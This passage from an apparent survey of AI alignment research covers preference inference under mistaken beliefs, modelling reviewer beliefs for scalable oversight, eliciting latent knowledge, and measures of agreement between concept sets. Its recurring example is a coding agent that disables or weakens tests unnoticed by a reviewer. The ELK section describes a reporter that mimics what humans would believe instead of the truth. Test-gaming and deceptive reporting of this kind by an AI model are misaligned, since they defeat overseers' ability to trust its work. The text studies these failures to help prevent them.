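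### How large the error can be

Rane and colleagues also ask how much a system could lose by ignoring construals. They compare two *policies*, or rules for choosing actions. The system learns one by assuming that the person planned with the true model, and the other by taking the construal into account. The *return* of a policy is the total reward it earns on the real task, where a reward one step later counts for only *γ* (gamma) times as much. The difference between the two returns has an upper limit:

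Gap ≤ *γ* × *R*max / (1 − *γ*)² × *D*

Here *R*max is the largest reward, ignoring its sign, and *D* is the mismatch between the true model and the construal. *D* is calculated by summing the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for each possible result of an action in a situation, then taking the largest sum across all actions and situations.

With *γ* = 0.9, *R*max = 1 and *D* = 0.1, the limit is (0.9 × 1 / 0.01) × 0.1 = 9. The largest possible return, from earning 1 at every step forever, is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A mismatch of 0.1 is small. It could arise if a person believes an action works 90% of the time when it works 95% of the time. The formula therefore does not rule out losing 90% of the largest possible return through a slight misunderstanding, but it does not predict such a loss.

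The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020), the source of the bound, gives an example with three states. One action leads to a state with a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a state with a reward of −1. In the expert's environment, the good action fails 5% of the time, which gives a mismatch of 0.1. The good action never fails in the learner's environment, but the learner matches how often the expert visited each state, so it takes the bad action 5% of the time. With *γ* = 0.9, the loss is 0.9, a tenth of what the bound allows.

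The bound is uninformative for a misunderstanding like Alice's. She is certain that she can't walk through a building when in fact she certainly can, so the mismatch is 2, the highest possible value. The bound is then 180, although returns can't differ by more than 20 when rewards lie between −1 and 1. Viano and colleagues proved the bound for an expert who acts in a different environment from the learner. Rane and colleagues apply it, without a separate proof, to a person who acts in the same environment but plans with a different model. The formula is most useful as a guide to what raises the risk, namely a larger mismatch, larger rewards and a longer planning horizon.

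Viano and colleagues propose a way to limit the damage without working out what the expert's model is. They train the learner against an imaginary opponent that sometimes takes control and makes the worst available move. In their grid-world tests, this method did better than the standard one as the mismatch grew, but sometimes did slightly worse when the mismatch was small. It works best with a rough estimate of the mismatch's size.

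### The experiments with notches

Rane and colleagues tested their idea on maze-like grids with a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks of nine cells. Most of a block's cells are impassable, but a person can walk through the lighter-coloured ones, called *notches*. The simulated demonstrators either used the notches or treated each block as solid. Half of the demonstrators preferred the pink goal and half the yellow one, which made four types, and each type crossed three grids.

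A demonstrator who prefers pink but does not notice the notches can reach the pink goal in only one of the three grids and settles for yellow in the other two. Standard inference concluded with high confidence that this demonstrator preferred yellow. Joint inference correctly identified pink, even though the demonstrator had reached the pink goal only once. For the demonstrators who used the notches, the two methods performed about equally well.

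Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people. Participants marked two statements about each demonstrator as true or false: that the demonstrator realised they could walk through notches, and that the demonstrator preferred pink to yellow.

| Did the demonstrator notice the notches? | Preferred goal | Participants who inferred the preference correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Pink | 99% |
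| Yes | Yellow | 98% |
| No | Pink | 70% |
| No | Yellow | 98% |

Even in the hard case, participants did better than chance (50%), but three in ten still misread the demonstrator. Their answers correlated more closely with joint inference (0.97) than with standard inference (0.76). Each correlation uses only four points, one per type of demonstrator, so the comparison is weak evidence that people reason by joint inference.

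The instructions also helped participants a lot by explaining that some people overlook notches and that everyone heads for their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. The study therefore shows that most people can use this information when they have it, but not that they would think of the explanation themselves. The joint model had the same advantage, because the researchers specified which feature a person might miss. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless such features and that a simple list of construals would not be enough.

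### Reading ratings through a reviewer's beliefs

Developers also train AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, and the same problem arises when the judges miss something. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) presents a theory of how to interpret such feedback. It starts from the person's *ontology*, the set of features they think in and value. A *human belief model* describes which of these features each piece of behaviour has, which ones the person believes it has, and how the person might value them.

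Suppose a reviewer cares about two features of a coding job: the tests pass, which has value *p*, and the agent weakened a test, which has value *w*. The reviewer rates the job by adding up the values of the features they believe are present.

| Job | True features | Features the reviewer believes are present | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The agent repairs the code | passing | passing | 1 |
| B. The agent disables a test, and the reviewer doesn't notice | passing, weakened | passing | 1 |
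| C. The agent disables a test, and the reviewer notices | passing, weakened | passing, weakened | −4 |

From jobs A and B alone, a system that assumes the reviewer sees everything will conclude that *p* = 1 and *p* + *w* = 1, so *w* = 0 and weakening a test does no harm. A system with the right belief model will learn only that *p* = 1, because neither rating depends on *w*. Job C then shows that *p* + *w* = −4, so *w* = −5, and the system can infer that job B was also worth −4 to the reviewer, who rated it 1. Without the belief model, the ratings of B and C would seem to contradict each other, and a system that averaged them would estimate *w* at −2.5, half its true size.

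The remaining *ambiguity* is whatever the ratings leave undecided about the true worth of behaviour. A belief model is *complete* if no ambiguity remains, meaning that any permitted change to the person's values that leaves every rating the same also leaves the true worth of every job the same. With only jobs A and B, the model is incomplete, because changing *w* affects the worth of job B but neither rating. An assumption can also complete the model. If the system already knew that this reviewer dislikes a weakened test five times as much as they like a passing result, the first two ratings would be enough.

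A system will rarely know exactly which features a reviewer uses, so the theory allows a looser requirement called *covering*. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true worth and ratings that the other allows. Suppose the system has separate features for loosened and disabled tests, while the reviewer thinks only of weakened tests. The system's model can represent the reviewer's values by assigning −5 to both features. It covers the reviewer's model as long as it also correctly represents which weakened tests the reviewer notices.

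In this example, the system's categories subdivide the reviewer's. Features based on the type of edit would not work, because edits of the same type can fall into different reviewer categories.

A covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the exact one. For example, job C involved a disabled test. The reviewer's rating of job C determines the value of every weakened test under the reviewer's categories, but under the system's finer categories it doesn't determine the value of loosened tests. The reviewer would also have to notice and rate a loosened test. Using finer categories can therefore protect a system against guessing the reviewer's categories wrongly, but the system will need more feedback.

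The theory assumes the system has the person's rating of everything they might observe, whereas a real system has a limited number of inconsistent ratings. The practical method that *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* suggests is also untested. A wrong belief model could be worse than none. If the reviewer noticed the disabled test in job B and accepted it because the test was obsolete, a system whose belief model implied that the reviewer had missed it would overrule a well-informed approval.

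### Whether behaviour can separate beliefs from preferences

Many combinations of beliefs and preferences predict the same behaviour, which is a serious objection to these methods. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalise the objection in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including their biases and mistakes, a *planner*. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Alice may want the bakery and misunderstand the buildings, or she may want nothing and follow a fixed routine, or she may hate every place she goes and always choose the worst option by mistake.

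Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not help an AI system work out what that person wants. A short program can turn any explanation into the behaviour it predicts, and another can turn that behaviour into a trivial explanation, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the person did, so no explanation can be much simpler than the trivial ones. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also gives an explanation of about the same complexity, but one in which the person wants the opposite.

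More observation may not help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. They conclude that a system needs *normative assumptions* about which preferences are plausible and what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't learn these from behaviour alone. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

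The objection rules out inferring preferences with no assumptions about how people plan. It is less damaging to Rane and colleagues, who assume that a demonstrator's preference stays the same across the grids, that the demonstrator plans sensibly within a construal and that only two construals are possible. Conclusions can still be sensitive to such assumptions. In the example of the three walks, an observer who initially thought there was less than about an 8% chance that Alice believed all the buildings were locked would still conclude that she preferred the restaurant.

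Developers can test some of these assumptions on tasks where they already know what people want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes research that used such tasks to estimate what people believe their actions will lead to. Rawat and Rust give the example of tennis serves, where the players' aims are known and their choices can reveal their beliefs. This approach still assumes that people plan in a similar way on tasks where their aims are unknown.

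Changing the situation can provide further evidence, but not always. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who repeatedly choose between options that sometimes succeed, while an observer sees their choices but not the results. Suppose a person recognises every success but mistakes 40% of failures for successes. An option that succeeds half the time will seem to them to succeed 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. Now suppose a second person perceives results accurately, and their options really do succeed as often as the first person's seem to. If both start with the same beliefs and use the same rule for choosing, they will make each choice with the same probability, so the observer could never tell them apart, however many choices it saw.

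Biechy and colleagues then let the observer make a favoured option fail several times in a row. A person with accurate perception gives the option up, while a person with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it, because they discount failures more heavily the more confident they are. The observer can therefore tell the two apart. The observer cannot use this test to detect a person who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure, because that person reacts to the forced failures as an unbiased person would.

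A less harmful intervention is to point out the distinction the person may have missed. If someone tells Alice that the building is unlocked and she then goes to the bakery, her earlier choices probably reflected what she knew rather than what she liked. A coding agent could likewise tell the reviewer that job B disabled a test and ask for a new rating. It would have to describe the edit in terms the reviewer understands.

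## Translating an AI system's categories into the overseer's

A coding agent that reports to a reviewer has to translate its categories into the reviewer's. How well it can do this depends on how the two sets of categories divide the same cases.

### Three kinds of mismatch

In the earlier example, 90 of 100 edits to a project's tests are sound and 10 weaken a test. The table shows how three hypothetical agents sort these edits differently.

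| Relation to the reviewer's categories | Agent's category | Sound edits | Weakened edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer | corrected | 60 | 0 |
| | extended | 20 | 0 |
| | tidied | 10 | 0 |
| | loosened | 0 | 5 |
| | disabled | 0 | 5 |
| Coarser | updated | 90 | 10 |
| Cross-cutting | lines changed | 60 | 5 |
| | lines added | 20 | 1 |
| | lines removed | 10 | 4 |

A rule that translates the finer agent's "loosened" and "disabled" into "weakened", and its other three categories into "sound", labels every edit correctly. The translation loses only detail, such as which tests someone must switch back on.

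There are 2⁵ = 32 possible rules for translating the AI system's five categories into the overseer's two labels, and only one is right. One labelled example from each category is enough to identify it. If the examples cover every category except disabled tests, two rules fit them equally well, and one of those rules labels every disabled test as sound.

No rule can recover the reviewer's distinction from the coarser agent's category "updated". The agent can truthfully report that about one in ten such edits weakens a test, but it could only guess which ones. The reviewer has to get the distinction another way, for instance by running the original tests on the new code or training a separate program to classify the edits.

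Each of the cross-cutting agent's categories contains both sound and weakened edits. A rule that translates "lines removed" as "weakened" catches 4 of the 10 weakened edits but wrongly flags 10 sound ones. It would be better to give the reviewer the odds that an edit is weakened, which are 29% for removed lines, 8% for changed lines and 5% for added lines. The reviewer can use these odds to decide where to look first, but not to determine whether a particular edit is weakened. Outside information can also help. If the sound removals all deleted exact duplicates, a reviewer who can check for duplicates can separate them from the weakened ones.

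Researchers measure what a translation loses with conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the overseer's category that remains once the system's category is known. Here it is zero only for the agent with the finer categories.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even when a correct translation exists, training may not find it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses this problem with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. A model called the *predictor* takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people.

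Some of those actions may be too complicated for people to follow. Such an action might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted footage would still look perfect. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. This is *latent knowledge*, information that a model uses but does not show in its output.

Developers could train a *reporter*, a second component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train it on cases simple enough for people to answer confidently, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones.

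"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls the desired reporter a *direct translator*, meaning one that answers a person's questions by translating what the predictor knows into the person's categories. For example, a person might think of a diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor records what is at every point in space. The direct translator finds the diamond's position and looks up which of the person's places contains it. Because the predictor's categories are finer than the person's in this example, there is an exact rule for translating them into the person's.

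Training could instead produce a *human simulator*, which takes the predicted footage and works out what a person watching it would conclude. In every training case the person can tell what happened, so the two reporters give the same answers and score equally. They differ only when the footage would fool a person, and the training data contains no such cases because nobody could label them reliably. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

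Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to collect better data and describe how each could fail:

- A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label what really happened. A reporter could pass this test by simulating a more thorough observer, one who checks for every trick a human might think of. It would still miss tricks that rely on physics no human understands.
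- AI assistants could teach people more science, so that they can label harder cases. Training a model to predict well may be much cheaper than finding explanations that people can follow, however, so the predictor could stay ahead.
- A search could look for whatever change to the human's model of the world gives the best predictions, and people could adopt the result. The best model might have no place for "diamond" or "robber", which would leave people unable to use it to answer the original question.

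### Why a larger difference can favour the wrong reporter

Since the data cannot distinguish between the two reporters, developers might try to favour the direct translator through its structure. Selecting for simplicity looks promising at first, because a human simulator has to contain the person's whole model of the world, whereas a direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms.

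This advantage can disappear as the predictor grows. The human simulator stays the same size because the human's model doesn't change, but the translator's definitions may become longer. Christiano and colleagues give the example of counting the people in a room from a description in terms of solid objects, then molecules, then atoms, then fields. Suppose, for illustration, that simulating the reviewer takes 1,000 rules and that direct translation takes one rule for every ten categories in the predictor. The translator is then simpler only if the predictor has fewer than 10,000 categories.

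Penalising the reporter's computing time is more promising, because a direct translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions, while a human simulator has to work through the human's model from scratch. That advantage matters only if the training cases require difficult reasoning, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that they do.

Developers could also penalise reporters that depend on the last steps of the predictor's computation, where the finished footage appears, but a bad reporter can sometimes avoid this penalty by working out from earlier steps what people will believe. Suppose a robber disables the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is disabled, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the theft is still undecided.

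These are arguments about what could happen, not experimental results. Christiano and colleagues look for any conceivable failure and don't claim that present systems would learn the human simulator. They worry most about models whose internal categories are messy mixtures rather than finer or coarser versions of human categories. They call the task of matching a model's ontology to a person's *ontology identification*. In 2021 they could not tell whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

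### Whether a reporter can safely go beyond its examples

Some researchers have tried to show that no automatic method can solve ontology identification safely. They consider a method that takes a predictor and a set of cases people can label correctly, and produces a reporter. The reporter must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may wrongly answer "no", and it must correctly answer "yes" in at least one case outside the labelled set.

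These modest demands seem to be enough to eventually answer every question correctly, as long as the method can always find another case. People could add each newly answered case to the labelled set and run the method again. Neither the old reporter nor the new one ever gives a false "yes", so a combined reporter that answers "yes" whenever either of them does never gives one either.

Labels for plain facts about ordinary cases seem unlikely to be enough to teach a reporter how to extend concepts to strange cases, because the right extension depends partly on what people want. Suppose a robotic surgeon turns a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog looks healthy, but it will starve because its body can't use any food on Earth. Doing the same to a diamond would be harmless. The reporter would therefore have to extend "healthy" and "in the vault" differently under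 the same change. The proponents suspect that no method can teach this from such labels, but they have not proved it.

Critics reply that repetition cannot create evidence, since the reporter infers every new label itself. Proponents answer that the steps might be a slow way of working out what the original labels already implied. Perfect safety is also unrealistic. A reporter with an independent 0.1% chance of error at each step has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. A reporter could also improve endlessly without covering every case. For example, a program that classifies short documents could learn to ignore one trailing space, then two, then three, and never get better at long documents.

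Another reply is that a reporter could answer "ambiguous" in strange cases, and the system could choose plans with clear outcomes. But the reporter would have to recognise which cases are strange in a way that matters. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would not think to mark the dog as ambiguous.

If no labelled example contains a disabled test, the labels fit both a reviewer who considers disabled tests sound and one who considers them weakened. A reporter that must never wrongly answer "sound" therefore cannot give that answer for a disabled test. It can do better only by assuming something about how the reviewer extends the concept, for example that anything preventing a test from catching faults weakens it. Machine learning always relies on some assumptions of this kind, and people often grasp one another's concepts from a few examples. Translation may therefore still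 work in practice, but labels alone cannot guarantee it.

### When a machine's variable deserves a human name

Developers often label a number inside a model with a human word, such as the "weakened test" score. In *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) set out when such a name is justified. They picture a person with a set of knobs, each controlling one feature of the world that the person understands. The person turns a knob, watches the machine's variables and tries to work out which one corresponds to that feature. If the person succeeds, they can give the feature's name to the variable.

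Let *G*ᵢ be a feature the person understands and *M*ⱼ a machine variable that ought to be interpretable. The machine's variables are *aligned* with the person's features if each one can take the form

*M*ⱼ = *μ*ⱼ(*G*ᵢ, *N*ⱼ), with *i* = *π*(*j*)

Here *π* (pi) assigns one feature to each variable and leaves no feature without a variable, *N*ⱼ is independent noise, and *μ*ⱼ (mu) turns the feature into the variable's value. Two conditions must hold:

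1. As long as *G*ᵢ stays fixed, *M*ⱼ does not change, even if someone forcibly changes every other feature.
2. The average value of *M*ⱼ always rises as *G*ᵢ rises, or always falls.

Suppose *G*ᵢ is the amount by which an agent raised a test's permitted error, and ranges from 0 to 10. A variable equal to *G*ᵢ² meets both conditions. A variable equal to *G*ᵢ plus the number of deleted lines fails the first, because it mixes two features. A variable that takes the values 7, 2, 9 and 5 when *G*ᵢ is 1, 2, 3 and 4 passes the first condition but fails the second. It contains the information, but a rise in the variable doesn't show whether *G*ᵢ rose or fell. A variable that has the same value when *G*ᵢ is 5 or 6 also fails the second condition, because it is too coarse.

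Many categories have no natural order, and a machine may spread one concept over several variables. For these cases, Marconato and colleagues match groups of variables to groups of concepts. Variables may mix within a group but not between groups, and the mapping must be reversible and simple enough for a person to anticipate. They acknowledge that what a person can anticipate depends on their knowledge and mental limits, so the requirement has no exact test. The vocabulary must also be that of the particular person receiving the explanation. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" in an explanation that would be meaningless to a patient if it used the same term.

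*Concept leakage* occurs when a variable named after one concept also carries information about another. In one example, developers train a model on pictures of small white shapes, all centred, with correct labels for shape and size. They then freeze the model and show it shapes near the top-right and bottom-left corners. If another program can predict the corner from the "shape" and "size" variables, those variables also carry information about position.

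Marconato and colleagues measure leakage by choosing a label *Y* that depends only on features the named variables should not contain:

Λ = best average log-probability of *Y* using the named variables − best average log-probability of *Y* without them

Suppose the two corners are equally common, and a program using the variables predicts the right one 70% of the time, with 70% confidence. The average base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct corner is −0.88 with the variables and −1 without them, so the leakage Λ (lambda) is 0.12 bits. Complete knowledge of the position would give 1 bit. Λ is zero if the variables contain nothing about the unwanted features, which alignment guarantees. Λ can also be zero without alignment, because a variable can scramble its own concept without containing any other.

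A close match between a variable and its labels is weak evidence that the variable's name is accurate. If every weakened test in the training data involved deleted lines, the "weakened test" score could match the labels perfectly by measuring deletions. It would miss an agent that weakens tests without deleting anything. To check for this, a developer could vary the number of deleted lines separately from whether the test was weakened, and see whether the score changes with the number of deletions.

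### When a missing concept distorts the others

When overseers lack a concept, the concepts they do have can also relate to each other in ways they can't explain. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance from the North and South Poles, expecting one distance to grow whenever the other shrinks. Descending below the surface of a round Earth reduces both distances, which the traveller can't explain without the concept of depth.

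A reviewer could be in the same position. Suppose the reviewer tracks how many tests pass and how many faults users find, and expects more passing tests to mean fewer faults. If the agent starts weakening tests, both numbers rise, and the reviewer lacks the concept "weakened test" that would explain why.

Parisini and colleagues turn this pattern into a test. They represent two known concepts, *r* and *l*, and a feature *j* that a program has extracted from inside a model, as directions in the model's internal space. *Z* is the similarity between the two known concepts, and *S* is the similarity between a known concept and the extracted feature. Both range from −1 to 1. The three are *frustrated* if

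sign(*Z*ᵣₗ) ≠ sign(*S*ᵣⱼ × *S*ₗⱼ)

In the reviewer's case, *Z* is negative because passing tests and faults normally oppose each other. Both values of *S* are positive, so their product is positive and its sign differs from that of *Z*. The size of that product measures how strong the frustration is.

The similarity measure gives most weight to directions that affect the task. For directions *u* and *v*, it is *u*ᵀ*Fv* / √(*u*ᵀ*Fu* × *v*ᵀ*Fv*). The matrix *F* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*)*gg*ᵀ over cases where a classifier is unsure of its answer. Here *p* is the classifier's probability of one answer, and *g* lists how strongly its output responds to a small change in each internal number. In 50 simulations each of a round and a flat Earth, frustration was higher on the round Earth under this measure (p-value 0.0054), while ordinary geometric similarity showed no clear difference (p-value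 0.118).

Three concepts can all oppose one another, just as three arrows set 120 degrees apart on a page all point partly away from each other. Calling the pattern a contradiction is therefore a little too strong, but frustration does conflict with a person's expectation that two things opposed to a third should go together. It is a reason to look for a missing concept, though it doesn't prove that one exists.

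A missing concept also limits accuracy. Parisini and colleagues derive the best accuracy available to someone who sees only the known concepts. In a simple case of their formula, one known and one hidden concept contribute equally to a yes-or-no answer. The known concept has variance 1, as does the part of the hidden concept that it can't predict. If *c* is the covariance between the two concepts, the best accuracy is

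1/2 + arctan(|1 + *c*|)/π

This is 75% if the concepts are unrelated, 81% if *c* is 0.5 and 65% if *c* is −0.5. A hidden concept therefore does more damage when it pulls the answer in the opposite direction from the known concept.

Parisini and colleagues used 600 simulated datasets to compare an unrestricted model with one that had to base its answer on the known concepts. The restricted model was less accurate when the hidden concept conflicted with the known ones than when it reinforced them. The unrestricted model did about equally well in both conditions (*p* = 0.13), so the restricted model's lower accuracy was due to its limited vocabulary rather than a harder task.

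The researchers also tried two real tasks. One was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines from positive sentiment, negative sentiment and sentiment intensity. The other was to tell gulls from terns by white upperparts, a gull-like shape and a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, adding the third concept reduced the frustration between the first two (*p* = 0.0488 for each). The evidence is thin because it comes from ten rounds of cross-validation that reuse much of the same data, and because the researchers chose concepts they already knew had the conflicting pattern. The experiments show that naming a missing concept can make the others fit together better, but they don't show that the test can find a concept nobody has thought of.

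### Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

Translation would be much easier if AI systems and people ended up with similar concepts. *Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of work by the researcher John Wentworth, describes the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. An abstraction is a compact summary that keeps the information useful for prediction. For example, the temperature of a gas is a single number that replaces the positions and speeds of countless molecules.

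Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one learner's concept must be recoverable from another's. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. A latent Λ (here a concept, not the measure of leakage) is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: Λ accounts for everything the observations have in common, so P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).
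- *Redundancy*: either observation alone is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

Temperature meets both conditions for two well-separated parts of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Someone can work out the temperature from either part alone, and once they know it, they can learn nothing more about the molecules in one part by examining those in the other.

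The central theorem is that any latent that mediates between the observations determines any latent that is redundant across them. A redundant latent can be read from either observation, so it contains only information they share, and the mediator contains all of that information. If Alice's latent is natural, it is therefore a function of any mediating latent Bob uses. Conversely, Alice can be sure of a translation only if her latent can be read from each of *X*₁ and *X*₂, because Bob could use either one as his latent. Both results hold approximately when their conditions do.

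The reviewer's concept only has to be redundant, meaning that either of two separate pieces of evidence is enough to determine it. For example, if each piece reveals whether a test was weakened, and the agent's own variables explain everything the two pieces have in common, then some function of the agent's variables gives the reviewer's answer.

Narrow distinctions often lack that redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. Unless the coin is nearly fair, either batch is enough to tell which side it favours, so the theorem covers that distinction. It doesn't cover the exact bias, because a coin that lands heads 60% of the time will usually give between 57% and 63% heads in a batch, which makes it hard to distinguish from a 61% coin.

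The same is true of the test edits. The changed code and the program's later behaviour may each reveal that a test was weakened. But the only evidence of whether the agent weakened it deliberately may be in the agent's reasoning, and in that case the theorem gives no guarantee. A narrow category can still leave evidence in many places, since DNA from any part of a dog can help identify its breed. But many narrow categories add few clues beyond those for middle-level categories, as Rosch and colleagues found with furniture.

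*Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the hypothesis itself, and related criticism holds that abstractions depend on the observer. Even the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into observations. Temperature is natural for large, separate parts of a gas, but neighbouring molecules affect one another in ways that temperature doesn't capture, so someone has to choose the scale. Learners with limited capacity also have to choose which regularities to track, and a reviewer has reasons to choose differently from a file-backup program.

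Defenders of the hypothesis that AI systems and humans converge on similar categories can argue that differences in detail are compatible with it when one set of categories fits inside the other, as a birdwatcher's "robin" fits inside everyone else's "bird". This argument fails when categories overlap but neither contains the other. Critics have also asked what would count as evidence against the hypothesis, since its supporters do not treat every failure to converge as a refutation.

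Wentworth and Lorell note that natural latents don't always exist, and that the interesting ones are usually approximate. A natural latent also need not be compact. For example, if *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two copies of a long file, the natural latent is the whole file.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that convergence is largely the default, citing the fact that children learn words from a handful of examples and that neural networks contain structure people can interpret. This evidence can make it plausible that both sides share a concept of "test", but it doesn't show that they agree on which tests count as weakened. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it is short or easy to learn. A reporter trained on labelled cases could still end up predicting what the reviewer would conclude.

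## How agreement between category sets is measured

A translation between two category sets can work in one direction and fail in the other, but most of the common measures of agreement combine both directions into one number. Researchers measure agreement in two ways. If both sides have sorted the same cases into explicit categories, they compare the two sortings. If one side has no explicit categories, as with a model's internal representations, they compare which cases count as alike on each side.

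### Information lost in each direction

Pick a case at random, and let *O* be the overseer's category for it and *M* the model's. The *entropy* of the overseer's categories is the uncertainty about *O* before anyone looks at the case, measured in bits:

H(*O*) = − sum over categories *o* of *p*(*o*) × log₂ *p*(*o*)

With two equally likely categories the entropy is 1 bit, and with four it is 2 bits. The conditional entropy H(*O* | *M*) is what remains of that uncertainty once *M* is known, and H(*M* | *O*) is the same quantity in the other direction. *Mutual information* is the reduction in uncertainty, and it comes out the same from either side:

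I(*M*; *O*) = H(*O*) − H(*O* | *M*) = H(*M*) − H(*M* | *O*)

Suppose the overseer sorts eight equally likely items, numbered 1 to 8, into four pairs, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8}. The model sorts them into two groups of four, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}. An item's pair determines its group, so H(*M* | *O*) is 0. Its group leaves two equally likely pairs, so H(*O* | *M*) is 1 bit. The mutual information is H(*O*) − H(*O* | *M*) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

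Now suppose the model keeps its two groups but the overseer sorts the items into {1, 2, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 7, 8}. Each of the model's groups contains two items from each of the overseer's, so knowing an item's category in one set gives no information about its category in the other. Both conditional entropies are 1 bit and the mutual information is 0.

### Correcting for chance

The *Rand index* measures raw agreement as the share of item pairs that both sides put together or both keep apart. Two people who sorted items at random would still agree on some pairs. In the cross-cutting case, eight items make 28 pairs, of which both sides put 4 together and keep 8 apart. The Rand index is therefore 12/28, or 0.43, even though neither category set carries any information about the other.

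The *adjusted Rand index* subtracts the agreement expected from random sortings with the same category sizes:

Adjusted index = (index − expected index) / (maximum index − expected index)

For this version, the index is the number of pairs that both sides put in the same category. In the nested case, the model groups 12 pairs this way and the overseer groups 4, all of which are among the model's 12. Random sorting would produce 12 × 4 / 28 = 1.71 shared pairs on average. The formula uses the average of 12 and 4, which is 8, as the maximum, so the score is (4 − 1.71) / (8 − 1.71) = 0.36. In the cross-cutting case, the score is −0.17 because the two sides share only 4 pairs, fewer than the average of 5.14 that random sorting would produce.

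Nguyen, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, showed that mutual information also needs to be corrected for chance agreement. They generated 10,000 random sortings for each number of categories and compared them with a fixed "true" sorting. The average score rose with the number of categories, even after they rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, so a random sorting into seven categories would tend to score higher than a random sorting into three. The effect was largest when each category had few members. Tests of narrow categories are therefore especially likely to produce agreement by chance, because they often have few cases per category.

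Their *adjusted mutual information* applies the formula above to mutual information. In the nested case, random sorting would give 0.43 bits on average. Using the average of the two entropies, 1.5 bits, as the maximum gives a score of (1 − 0.43) / (1.5 − 0.43) = 0.53.

The correction matters most when a model gives every case a category of its own. Plain mutual information is then as high as it can be, because each of the model's categories falls inside one of the overseer's. The adjusted scores are both 0. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) explains the discrepancy by considering how much information it takes to send someone the overseer's labels when they already have the model's. The sender must first transmit a table of how the two sets overlap, and plain mutual information leaves out the information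 in that table. With one category per case, the table contains all the overseer's labels, so already having the model's labels doesn't shorten the message.

That table is in effect the translation rule between the two sets. If an agent gave each edit its own serial number, its categories would be finer than any reviewer's. A reviewer who had looked up every number would know everything about the old edits but would learn nothing about the next edit from its number.

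### Why one symmetric score hides the direction

The table adds a third case, in which the model has the four pairs and the overseer has the two groups of four. *Normalised* mutual information is mutual information divided by the average of the two entropies.

| | Model coarser | Model finer | Cross-cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's category left uncertain, H(*O* \| *M*) | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
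| Model's category left uncertain, H(*M* \| *O*) | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Adjusted mutual information | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.13 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.17 |

The first two columns have the same four single scores and differ only in the conditional entropies. An overseer who reads the coarser model's labels loses half of the information in their own categories, while an overseer who reads the finer model's labels loses none.

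A symmetric score can rank two systems in the wrong order. In the earlier example of 100 test edits, the agent with five labels let the reviewer identify every weakened edit. Suppose a second agent uses the reviewer's own two labels but calls two of the ten weakened edits sound. Normalised mutual information is 0.44 for the first agent and 0.76 for the second. The first agent's score is low because its extra detail raises the entropy in the denominator.

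Jerdee and colleagues recommend dividing by the entropy of the true labels alone, here the reviewer's. The first agent then scores 1 and the second 0.70. They defend the resulting asymmetry with the example of labelling people by city or by country, where a person's city determines their country but not the reverse.

Another option is to report both directions. *V-Measure* (Rosenberg and Hirschberg, 2007) defines *homogeneity* as 1 − H(*O* | *M*)/H(*O*), which is 1 when each of the model's categories contains items from only one of the overseer's. *Completeness* is 1 − H(*M* | *O*)/H(*M*), which is 1 when each of the overseer's categories falls entirely within one of the model's. The coarser model in the table has a homogeneity of 0.5 and a completeness of 1, and the finer model has the reverse.

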